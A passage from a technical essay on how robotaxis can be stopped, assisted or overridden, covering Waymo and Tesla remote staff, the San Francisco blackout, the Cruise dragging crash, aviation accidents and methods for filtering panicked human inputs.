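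In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo along Highway 101 to San Francisco when it drove through a line of cones into a construction zone and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, and Slade heard an officer shouting "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the zone and took an exit. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) doesn't say whether Slade pressed a stop button, so the case shows only that the officer's shouts did not stop the car. Because of incidents like this one, Waymo recalled the software in almost 4,000 cars and restricted their freeway access while it worked on how they handle construction zones.

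In June 2026, Rojia Shahsavani was driving in Santa Monica when she saw three boys, whom she took to be between about 10 and 14, sitting on the window ledges of a moving Waymo. She phoned the company to ask it to stop the car. She told the Los Angeles Times (*Kids sit in windows as Waymo travels through Westside*, 2026) that the agent said Waymo could stop the car if it judged there was a threat, but kept telling her it was not the right place. The car drove on into Los Angeles with the boys still outside the windows, in traffic that she estimated was moving at 30 to 35 mph and later faster.

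Waymo did not respond to the newspaper, so only Shahsavani's account is available. An abrupt stop might have thrown the boys into the road, which would be a good reason to slow down gently but hardly a reason to continue through several intersections. The case also suggests a weakness in the emergency call. A person who has to approve the stop can keep looking for a better place, and the best practice's description of the call includes no time limit.

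Passengers who can't call for help are a harder problem. Remote staff in several cities have phoned the emergency services about unresponsive passengers, most of whom had fallen asleep. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026), Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, about 3% of which ended with someone going to hospital. If staff can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Most of these calls are false alarms too, but they burden ambulance crews instead of other road users.

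### Advice and remote driving

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote staff. The published replies include letters from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and the driverless truck maker Aurora (2026). Every company except Tesla told Markey that its staff assist the vehicles but don't drive them, although Waymo has an unused tool that comes close to remote driving.

When Waymo's driving system meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to the operations centre, where software assigns it to a free agent with the right certification. The agent answers or suggests a path around an obstacle, and the driving system checks the suggestion against current conditions before following, delaying or rejecting it. In one example from Waymo's letter, the car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The exchange takes seconds on average,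 and Waymo claims that the driving system resolves the vast majority of its questions before the agent replies.

Waymo's agents don't watch the cars between requests for help, so they avoid the problem Ford's engineers had of staying alert through hours of uneventful driving. But this also means no agent is watching when a driving system makes a mistake it doesn't detect. If a car drives into a construction zone without detecting a problem, it doesn't request help, and the agents find out only if a passenger, a police officer or someone nearby tells them.

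Tesla's staff can do more, including nudging the car forwards or backwards, changing its destination, locking or unlocking its doors and rebooting its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it. According to Tesla's letter, they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can drive no faster than 10 mph. The software first checks the connection quality and the car's condition. Tesla says remote driving lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

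Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped partly in a lane of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

Remote driving also increases the harm an outsider could do by breaking into the link. Aurora points out that its trucks don't allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so neither its staff nor an attacker could drive one remotely. Tesla relies on encryption, hardware-based logins and its speed limit for remote driving.

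### Staff numbers, delay and qualifications

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per agent, though not every car is on the road at once; China's national guidelines allow three. Averaged over the week, there were about 34 rides per agent per hour.

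Whether 43 cars per agent is too many depends on how often the cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Markey's office on the companies' replies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars ask for it. Waymo argues that its number of requests reveals little about the driving system, because the system resolves most of them itself. That is a fair objection to publishing the raw count, but it doesn't apply to publishing how often a car has to wait for an answer or how often an answer changes what the car does.

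Most of the companies disclosed how long a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote staff. At 15 m/s, a car travels 7.5 metres during a half-second delay.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance travelled at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | 1.5–2.1 m; 7.5 m at worst |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms (median) | 2.3 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.0 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms (median) | 3.8 m |
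| Motional | 300 ms from the car; 80 ms to the car | 4.5 m; 1.2 m |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | 5.0 m |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | – |

A remote driver is affected by both delays, because the picture has to reach the driver and the command has to travel back. For a link like Motional's, the delays total 380 milliseconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 5.7 metres, and the driver's reaction time adds to that. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of delay can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's 10 mph limit reduces the problem, since a car at that speed covers only about 2.2 metres in half a second.

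Senator Markey's office treats the longer delay in communicating with Waymo's overseas staff as a safety risk. For remote assistance, an extra tenth of a second matters much less than the seconds an agent needs to look at the scene and answer. It would matter if agents were trying to prevent a collision, but Waymo says its driving system handles all evasive action. The office makes a stronger point that no federal standard limits the delay, so each company sets its own threshold. It says Markey plans to introduce a bill that would set standards for delay, staff location and staff qualifications, and require companies to report on their operations.

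Companies also have to plan for losing the connection altogether. Waymo, Zoox and Aurora all told Markey that their vehicles can find a safe place to stop without help. If no Aurora specialist answers a truck's request, the truck should pull off the freeway by itself. This works for a single car with a dropped signal, but a hundred cars pulling over at once could block a neighbourhood.

The companies' requirements for staff are broadly similar, with licence checks, drug tests and training.

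| Company | Driving licence | Working hours and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US licence, with at least five years of driving history | 12-hour shifts; testing on reasonable suspicion |
| Tesla | US licence held for at least three years | About 7.5 hours of active work per shift; random testing |
| Waymo | US or Philippine licence, with five years of clean driving record | Shifts of about nine hours; 45% of agents tested at random every three months |

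About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and don't need a US driving licence. Markey's office objects that these agents may not know American road rules. Waymo says it trains them on local rules, recertifies every agent twice a year and keeps the most complex tasks for a team in the United States. The best-documented mistake by a remote agent happened in Michigan.

### Wrong answers and remote crashes

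On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo on a five-lane street in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

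This account comes from the preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 cars about a month earlier, after NHTSA began investigating similar incidents.

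Markey's office used the case to question whether the agent had a US licence and whether the connection was too slow. Neither is a likely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and the car was stopped, waiting for an answer that would have been the same a second later. The agent probably misread the scene or the question.

The case is more damaging to the companies' shared assurance that their driving systems reject bad advice. A driving system can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but when it requests help because it can't identify something, it is much less able to reject a wrong answer. The car was right to stop, and the human intervention replaced that decision with a wrong one, which had the same effect as a panic intervention even though nobody panicked.

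Remote driving has directly caused collisions. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports a third Tesla crash, after the two mentioned earlier.

| Date | Place | What the remote driver hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
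| May 2026 | Houston | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

In each case the car was stuck or needed help finding its way, and a remote driver took over. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that the Austin cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers. The Houston crash injured nobody. All three crashes happened at speeds within Tesla's 10 mph limit, which kept them minor but did not prevent them.

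Tesla's crash reports cover only crashes, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek notes. Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff drive cars remotely without hitting anything, so the three crashes could mean that remote driving is dangerous or that it is routine. The circumstances are more informative, because remote drivers take over in places the driving system couldn't handle, with a limited view and no feel for the car. A stump hidden in grass would be hard to see through a camera.

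Remote staff also help after crashes. When a Waymo hit a student walking in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the car stopped in its lane. The NTSB reported that an agent in Novi phoned 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

### When 1,500 cars needed help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

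City officials gave a fuller account at a hearing the following March. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, and first responders dealt with at least two. Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* put the total at nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or longer, a figure officials took from Waymo's data.

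If, for example, 1,500 cars each need one answer and 70 agents take 30 seconds per answer, clearing the queue takes almost 11 minutes. By then, many of the cars at the front will have reached another dark signal. On an ordinary day, 70 agents may be enough because the cars need help at different times. In a blackout, an earthquake or a software fault, they need it at the same time, so a staffing ratio based on average demand leaves too few agents in an emergency.

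The outage also knocked out mobile networks, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and some cars may have lost contact with the staff altogether. Other robotaxis boxed in some of the stalled cars. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society observed that staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately.

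Waymo paused its service during the outage, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It later explained that the confirmation requests dated from its early days, when the fleet was smaller. It is updating the cars with information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and blamed an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote staff.

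Waymo's fix reduces requests, which shortens queues but also gives people fewer chances to correct the car. The school-bus case suggests that the loss of these chances may matter little when the car is already right to be cautious. It would matter more when the car would keep going but an agent would have told it to stop.

### How police and fire crews stop or move a car

A police officer or firefighter can try to direct a robotaxi with hand signals, cones or flares. They can also try phoning the company or moving the car by hand. All three methods have failed at times.

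Signals work only if the driving system recognises them. In July 2026 NHTSA publicly criticised developers for a pattern of cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. In its letter, the agency rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases", called the failure a "functional insufficiency" and said developers should fix it immediately.

The phone is the usual alternative. Waymo has a hotline for first responders, and its US-based response team deals with the police and arranges towing. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency department, told the hearing that the city called the hotline 31 times during the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reported. One 911 dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. Because the hotline failed when the city needed it, fire crews would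 be better off with a line whose staff don't also handle requests from the cars, and with a way to move a car without a phone call.

Crews can move a car by hand more easily if it has a steering wheel, as Waymo's cars do. A Zoox or a Cybercab has none, so crews depend on remote staff, a tow truck or whatever emergency procedure the company provides. Tesla's remote staff can unlock the doors and move the car a short distance, which would help if crews could reach the staff.

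Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in a Phoenix suburb where Waymo operates, told the Los Angeles Times that crews want one standard way to immobilise a car, open its doors and contact its remote staff. Waymo says that it has trained more than 25,000 first responders, but only to deal with its own cars. But thieves and attackers would also learn to use a common control on the outside of every car. Koopman raises a similar concern about criminals who pose as police officers to stop a car, and suggests that passengers could check with an emergency dispatcher. A dispatcher could also confirm a crew's request before the car obeys, as long as the lines are working.

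### What each method can fix

The value of a stop request or remote help depends mostly on how much time there is and whether the driving system has noticed the problem.

| Situation | Stop request | Remote assistance | Remote driving, as Tesla allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car swerves at a phantom obstacle, two seconds from a crash | Too slow | Too slow, and nobody is watching | Unavailable above 2 mph |
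| The car drives into roadworks without detecting its mistake | Can end the trip, if the driving system obeys | Only if someone alerts the staff | Only once the car has almost stopped |
| The car is stuck in a dead end | No help | Often enough | Can free it, at some risk of a minor crash |
| A passenger is ill, or another passenger attacks them | Stops the car but doesn't bring help | Staff can call 911 and reroute the car | Rarely needed |
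| Someone outside threatens the passengers of a stopped car | Makes it worse | Staff can suggest a way out, if the system accepts it | Could move the car slowly, if staff respond in time |
| A blackout stops hundreds of cars | Works if the button needs no network, but may add to the blockage | Queues and lost connections | Queues and lost connections |

A company can improve several of these results by wiring the stop button directly into the car, adding staff for emergencies and giving fire crews their own line. These changes would not help a passenger whose car swerves into the path of a van, because no one using a button or a remote connection can act within two seconds. In a car without a steering wheel, only another part of the car could catch that failure in time.

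## Telling a genuine failure from a false alarm

Any part of a car must detect a failure before it can catch it within two seconds. An override needs the same information, because it should give the person full control if the driving system has failed, but a sudden pull on the wheel is probably a mistake if the system is working normally. Cars are good at detecting faults in their own equipment but poor at detecting when they have misinterpreted the road.

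### Equipment faults and misreadings

An equipment fault is a breakdown in the car's hardware or software, such as a dead sensor, a crashed computer or a brake leak. It usually leaves evidence inside the car, such as a lost signal, a drop in voltage, or weaker braking than the driving system commanded.

In a misreading, the equipment works as designed but the driving system interprets the road incorrectly. It may miss an object, mistake it for something else or wrongly predict where somebody will go. NHTSA's term "functional insufficiency", which it applied to robotaxis that drove into emergency scenes, covers weaknesses of this kind. If a car misses a row of cones, it has no data about them that could trigger an alarm.

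| Failure | Evidence inside the car | What an occupant might notice |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor stops working | The signal disappears | Usually nothing |
| The main computer crashes | Its regular messages to other computers stop | Perhaps a blank screen or a jolt |
| The brakes respond weakly | The car slows less than commanded | The car is slow to stop |
| The system misses an object | None | The object, if the occupant is looking |
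| The system misidentifies an object | None, unless the system is unsure | What the object really is |
| The system wrongly predicts a movement | None until the prediction fails | Sometimes a gesture or a glance that gives the person's intention away |

An occupant can add little when the equipment faults in the first three rows occur, because the car notices them sooner and may already be stopping. Occupants matter most when the car misreads its surroundings, since they can see the road themselves and know things the software may not. But they can help only if the mistake is visible from the seat and lasts long enough for them to react.

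Sometimes a system misreads a scene only partially. The Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin had low confidence in what it had detected and sent a query about it. Such uncertainty is useful evidence, but a system can also be wrong when its confidence is high.

### How a car detects a fault

The simplest check is a self-test. Each component tests itself when the car starts and during the drive, for example by sending a short message many times a second to show that it is still running. If the messages stop, another computer treats the component as failed. Self-tests find only the faults that their designers anticipated.

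The car can also compare components that measure the same thing. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the car can't tell which. With three, it can reject the one that disagrees with the other two. Comparison can catch a sensor that passes its self-test but sends plausible, false values. It doesn't help when all the sensors are wrong in the same way, as two cameras might be when they face a low sun.

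A third method is a separate monitor, a simpler computer that doesn't drive the car. It checks a few things, such as whether the planned path runs into something solid, and can order a stop. Engineers can test it more thoroughly than the whole driving system because it does less, which is also why Carey recommends relying on one small verified module. But an overly sensitive monitor will brake for obstacles that aren't there, which is dangerous with a truck close behind.

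Detecting a fault is of little use if the car can't stop safely afterward. A Level 4 car needs a second way to brake and steer, with its own power supply, and a second computer that can stop the car. In an ordinary car the driver's foot is part of the backup for the brakes, but a Cybercab has no pedal, so its backup has to be entirely mechanical or electronic.

The car's next action depends on how much it can still do. Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, included its scale of "degraded states" in an investigation report it filed with California's utilities regulator.

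| State | What has gone wrong | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Carried on for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | A fault in a safety system that the car can tolerate | Finished the trip under stricter limits, then returned to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that puts the car's ability to drive at risk | Pulled over to a safe place and parked |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Used the backup system to slow gradually and steer clear of places such as intersections |
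| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Braked quickly to a stop in its lane |

State 5 is the clearest case for opening an override fully, but by then the car is already braking to a stop, so an occupant with a wheel would have only a few seconds to do better than the car. A misreading alone doesn't register on the scale.

### Why a check needs its own sensors

A monitor that shares the driving system's sensors or software will often fail when the driving system does. Suppose a driving system misses a dangerous object once per million miles, and a monitor catches 99% of those misses. If the two fail independently, a dangerous object gets past both once per 100 million miles. But if 10% of the misses have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as mud on a shared sensor, and the monitor catches 99% of the rest, the rate is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.109 per million miles, or about once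 per 9 million miles. Improving the monitor to catch 99.9% of the remaining misses would barely lower this rate, while giving it its own sensor would lower it substantially.

Software can also be a shared cause of error. Two computers running the same program will make the same mistake from the same data, so a duplicate computer protects against a crashed processor but not against misinterpreted data. Two different programs trained on the same recordings of traffic may also fail in the same situations.

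A monitor's alarm doesn't have to be conclusive for the car to open the override. In the hypothetical fleet described earlier, after the maker had improved its software, occupants grabbed the wheel in alarm 820 times a year and were right 20 times. Suppose a monitor also raises an alarm in 90% of the 20 genuine failures and 5% of the 800 other cases. Its alarms would then coincide with 18 justified grabs and 40 mistaken ones, so fewer than a third of the grabs it supports would be justified.

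Opening the override in those 58 cases would still be worthwhile. With the earlier illustrative values, a 0.3 chance (s) that an occupant averts a crash in a genuine failure and a 0.02 chance (c) that a needless grab causes one, it would prevent 5.4 crashes and cause 0.8. Opening it in the other 762 cases as well would prevent 0.6 more crashes and cause about 15. If all crashes are equally severe, the override should open whenever the chance of a genuine failure is above c / (s + c), which is about 6% here. The weak point in the example is the assumed 90% detection rate for genuine failures, which is plausible for equipment faults but very optimistic for misreadings.

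### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the morning of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco flagged its right front camera for recalibration, and technicians finished the work by noon. That night the same car hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the street. The engineering consultancy Exponent, whose analysis is part of the Cruise filing, found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

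The pedestrian was crossing against the signal at 5th and Market Streets. She passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her back into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines scattered through the filing. The main events are listed below, in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her.

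| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The driving system's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian point to a collision, but it plans only for conflicts with its own path |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; braking now would just avoid her |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the crash as a side impact |
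| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds puts the car in a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The car's worst mistake was trying to pull out of traffic after the impact. Its software was supposed to keep it stopped after a frontal collision with a person, but could move it out of traffic after a less serious one. To locate the impact, the collision detector used the driving system's most recent record of nearby objects. The woman was lying so low that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, so the record placed her beside the car and the detector triggered the response for a less serious collision. A map error also contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane, where it was trying to go, but the map had the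 lane's edge in the wrong place.

The collision detector failed because it depended on the perception that had already gone wrong. A check on the wheels stopped the car. One wheel was turning at a different rate from the others because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement, and the software responded to the mismatch as it would to a fault. Without this check, the car could have travelled up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop. The check was meant for equipment faults, and it limited the harm from the misreading because it happened to use different sensors.

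Exponent and Koopman judge the first impact differently. Exponent concluded that reasonable human drivers probably couldn't have avoided it, since they need more than a second to react. Koopman points out that the car only had to brake when the woman landed in its lane, and that the industry promotes such fast reactions as an advantage of its cars. Koopman also recommends assuming that the reports, which Cruise commissioned, present the company as favourably as possible. Exponent and Koopman agree about the dragging. Exponent wrote that an alert driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

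### What a person could have known

The car had no passengers. A passenger looking ahead could have seen the woman stranded in the next lane and the Nissan hitting her, and even one looking at a phone would have felt the bumps. Koopman argues that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging, and might have slowed the car before the first impact.

An ordinary passenger would have had a harder but not impossible job. The car paused for a twentieth of a second and then took seven seconds to come to rest. Warned drivers take over after 2.72 seconds on average, so a passenger who understood the bumps might have acted while the car was still moving. But the usual stop request might have made no difference, because under industry guidance a car should first look for a place out of traffic, and the Cruise car was already doing that. The passenger would have needed a brake, or a separate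 command that made the car stop where it was and stay there.

Remote staff in Arizona understood what had happened better than the driving system did, even though they were using its cameras. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs without identifying them. One remote worker later described seeing her "flung onto hood" and said "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car was already pulling over. A person can correct the software's misreading by interpreting the same pictures differently, but the car was already dragging the woman by the time the staff had connected.

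Koopman concludes that after any detected collision the car should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves, even if it blocks traffic. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that keeping a safety driver in a still-developing robotaxi could also have prevented the dragging. Cruise had reason to prefer pulling over quickly, since San Francisco had criticised it for cars that stalled and blocked streets. Waiting is still the better default, because collisions are rare and a stationary car seldom makes an injury worse. The rule would need exceptions for places such as rail crossings.

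Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars after a crash and estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles when the crash happened. At the same rate, the 271 million miles that Waymo has now driven would produce between 3 and 27 such crashes. A fleet can therefore have a good record for years before one of its cars makes a misreading of this kind, and then have it happen repeatedly as the fleet grows.

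The remedy was an update to the collision detection software, which Cruise said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency closed its investigation in January 2025, by which time Cruise had ceased operations. The update addressed the misreading that Cruise had found, but an independent sensor under the car, or a rule that the car wait for a person, would also have covered some misreadings that Cruise hadn't found.

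### Qantas Flight 72: protection that acted on false data

Aviation has a longer record of people and automation overruling each other. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched its nose down at 37,000 feet without a command from either pilot. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

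The flight computers lower the nose when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, because the aircraft could stall. Three units measure this angle. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigator, the computers compared all three values and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two deviated, the computers instead used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. On this flight, one unit sent false spikes. The method couldn't handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so a false angle got through and the computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall.

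The ATSB attributed the accident to this design limitation combined with the unit's fault. The unit's built-in tests could detect almost every problem, but none was meant to catch this one. The accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within the certification limit for a hazard of that severity. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) records that Airbus then redesigned the calculation so that false data from any single unit could not affect it.

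The design lesson applies to cars almost unchanged. Automatic emergency braking, or an input filter that refuses a person's steering, is also a protection that can act on false data, so it needs its own check. The crew's part applies less well to cars. The command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, which left even trained pilots little chance to prevent the injuries. They responded well afterwards, judging that it might happen again and diverting to the nearest suitable airport.

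A car passenger can do something similar, without any skill, by ending the trip after an unexplained swerve. But the pilots also had to work through many warnings, most of them false. Car passengers would be much worse at that, so one plain message would serve them better. At least 60 of the plane's passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and the report's advice on seat belts applies fully to cars.

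### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor, and a system that was hard to counter

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people.

Both aircraft had software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor reported that the wing's angle was too steep. On the Lion Air flight that sensor was wrong. The pilots could raise the nose again, but MCAS kept pushing it down. They could have disabled it with two switches that cut power to the motor it used, but first they had to work out what was happening.

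Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) includes the design's reliance on a single angle sensor among them. The investigators also faulted Boeing's assumptions about pilots. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing had followed US guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* quotes the head of the Indonesian committee as saying that the flight manual and training left out MCAS.

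The finding about the single sensor applies directly to cars, so a car should never make a violent manoeuvre based on one sensor's reading if another sensor could check it. The finding about response times applies more strongly to car occupants than to pilots. If two professionals at the controls didn't diagnose a fault in three seconds, a carmaker can't count on a passenger to do so.

The comparison with pilots is weaker when it comes to countering the automation. Pilots can disable a faulty function and keep flying by hand, because they have the training and usually some height to spare. If a passenger disabled the driving system at 60 mph, nobody would be driving the car. For most occupants, the equivalent of the two switches is a control that brakes the car to a stop independently of the driving system. One press should be enough, and the driving system shouldn't be able to start the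 car again by itself.

### Überlingen: a person's instruction against a correct warning

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate directly with each other, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed their system's instruction, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

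Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the controller had not noticed the danger in time and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the automatic advice. It also blamed the organisations around them. The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, maintenance had disabled some of his equipment, and the international rules for when a controller's instructions conflicted with the automatic advice were incomplete and partly contradictory. International procedures now tell pilots to follow the automatic advice.

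For cars, the closest parallel is remote staff. Like the agent who told the Waymo in Austin that the school bus had no active signals, the controller was elsewhere, had only partial information, and gave an instruction that replaced a correct automatic response. Remote advice should therefore not cancel an evasive manoeuvre that a car has already begun.

The Überlingen rule, that pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system over the air traffic controller, doesn't justify letting a car's software always overrule its occupants. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system has one narrow task, gets its data independently of the controller's radar, and coordinates its advice with the other aircraft. A driving system makes thousands of judgments from its own sensors, with no independent check. The rule therefore fits a separate emergency brake that has detected a solid object ahead much better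 than it fits the driving system as a whole. Passengers, unlike pilots, can't learn the rule and practise it in a simulator, so the car would have to apply it for them.

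## Limiting the effect of a panicked input

To limit the effect of a panicked input, a car has to change how it responds to the steering wheel and pedals. The methods range from a steering wheel that ignores light touches to software that refuses a command. The gentler methods stop accidental inputs, such as a knee against the wheel, but let most panicked ones through. The stronger methods can stop panicked inputs, but they can also block the only person who has noticed that the car is making a mistake.

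### Thresholds, sequences and checks on the person

With a force threshold, the car ignores any push on the steering wheel weaker than a set amount. In their simulator, George and colleagues set it at 0.2 newton-metres, which is about one newton at the rim of an ordinary wheel, or the weight of a small apple. A higher threshold would screen out more bumps but few panicked inputs, because frightened people pull hard. In Mole's experiment, the drivers with the least time left steered the most sharply. A threshold high enough to block their steering would also block steering by anyone who was calm or had weak arms.

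The designer can also set a minimum duration for the push. Half a second is enough to rule out most accidental knocks, but a car at 35 mph travels nearly 8 metres in that time.

If the override threshold is too low, someone reaching for a bag can switch off the automated steering without realising it. To address this, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) normally requires Level 3 cars on motorways to sound a warning when the system switches off. It also bars them from switching to a lesser feature that keeps steering or holding the speed, because the driver might mistake that for the full system.

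Two-step deactivation requires a more deliberate action. Regulation 157's examples are a press held for a set time, a double press, and two separate inputs made at once. The driver must also be in control of the steering at that moment. This method suits someone who has decided to drive, but in an emergency it delays a justified override as much as a panicked one, because a startled person has to remember a procedure. Reading the manual may not help, since it didn't help Paula's drivers cancel false braking.

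The car can also check who is acting. A seat sensor and a camera can show whether somebody is in the driver's seat, awake and holding the wheel, which rules out a child reaching over from the back. Under Regulation 157, drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, they are looking at the rear-view mirrors, or their head movements are mainly directed at the driving task. Most panicking drivers would pass this test, because people look at what frightens them. The check is better at catching someone who has just woken up or is facing the back seat. But if dark glasses hide a driver's eyes from the camera, the car may ignore them even when they are right.

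### Predicting a bad takeover

A stronger check would predict what the person is about to do to the car. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested software that does this on 41 young drivers in a simulator built around a real car's cockpit. Each driver approached motorway roadworks 32 times at 100 km/h, received a warning 4 to 10 seconds ahead, and had to slow down and change lanes. Pressing the brake switched the automation off completely.

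The software observes half a second of driving and estimates how badly the person is judging distances, how strongly they react to objects looming ahead, and how delayed their movements are. It then simulates the next three seconds with a driver who has those weaknesses to predict whether there will be a collision.

Sun and colleagues evaluated the software on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision. It predicted the collision at least half a second ahead in 89.5% of them, one second ahead in 80.5% and two seconds ahead in 58.5%. A simple forecast that assumed every vehicle would keep its speed and direction predicted 22% of the collisions half a second ahead. The 200 cases were about 57% of all the collisions, so roughly 350 of the 1,312 takeovers, or more than a quarter, ended in a collision even though the car had warned the driver.

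If a filter blocked every takeover that the software flagged half a second ahead, it would let through 10.5% of these collisions, just below the 13.5% break-even false acceptance rate in the earlier worked example. If the car needed a full second to respond, the filter would let through 19.5%, which is above that rate. The comparison is rough because these drivers were responding to a warning, not a fright.

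More importantly, every test case was a collision, so software that always predicted a crash would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show how often this software would flag a takeover that was going well, which a designer needs to know to estimate how many justified overrides the filter would refuse. Observing for half a second also uses a quarter of the time available in a two-second emergency.

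### Blending the person's steering with the car's

With blending, the person and the driving system steer at the same time. In its simplest form, the car follows a weighted average of the two commands:

u = a × u_human + (1 − a) × u_car

Here a is the person's share of the authority, from 0 to 1. A motor often applies the car's share to the steering wheel, so the person can feel the car's push and the car can sense the person's.

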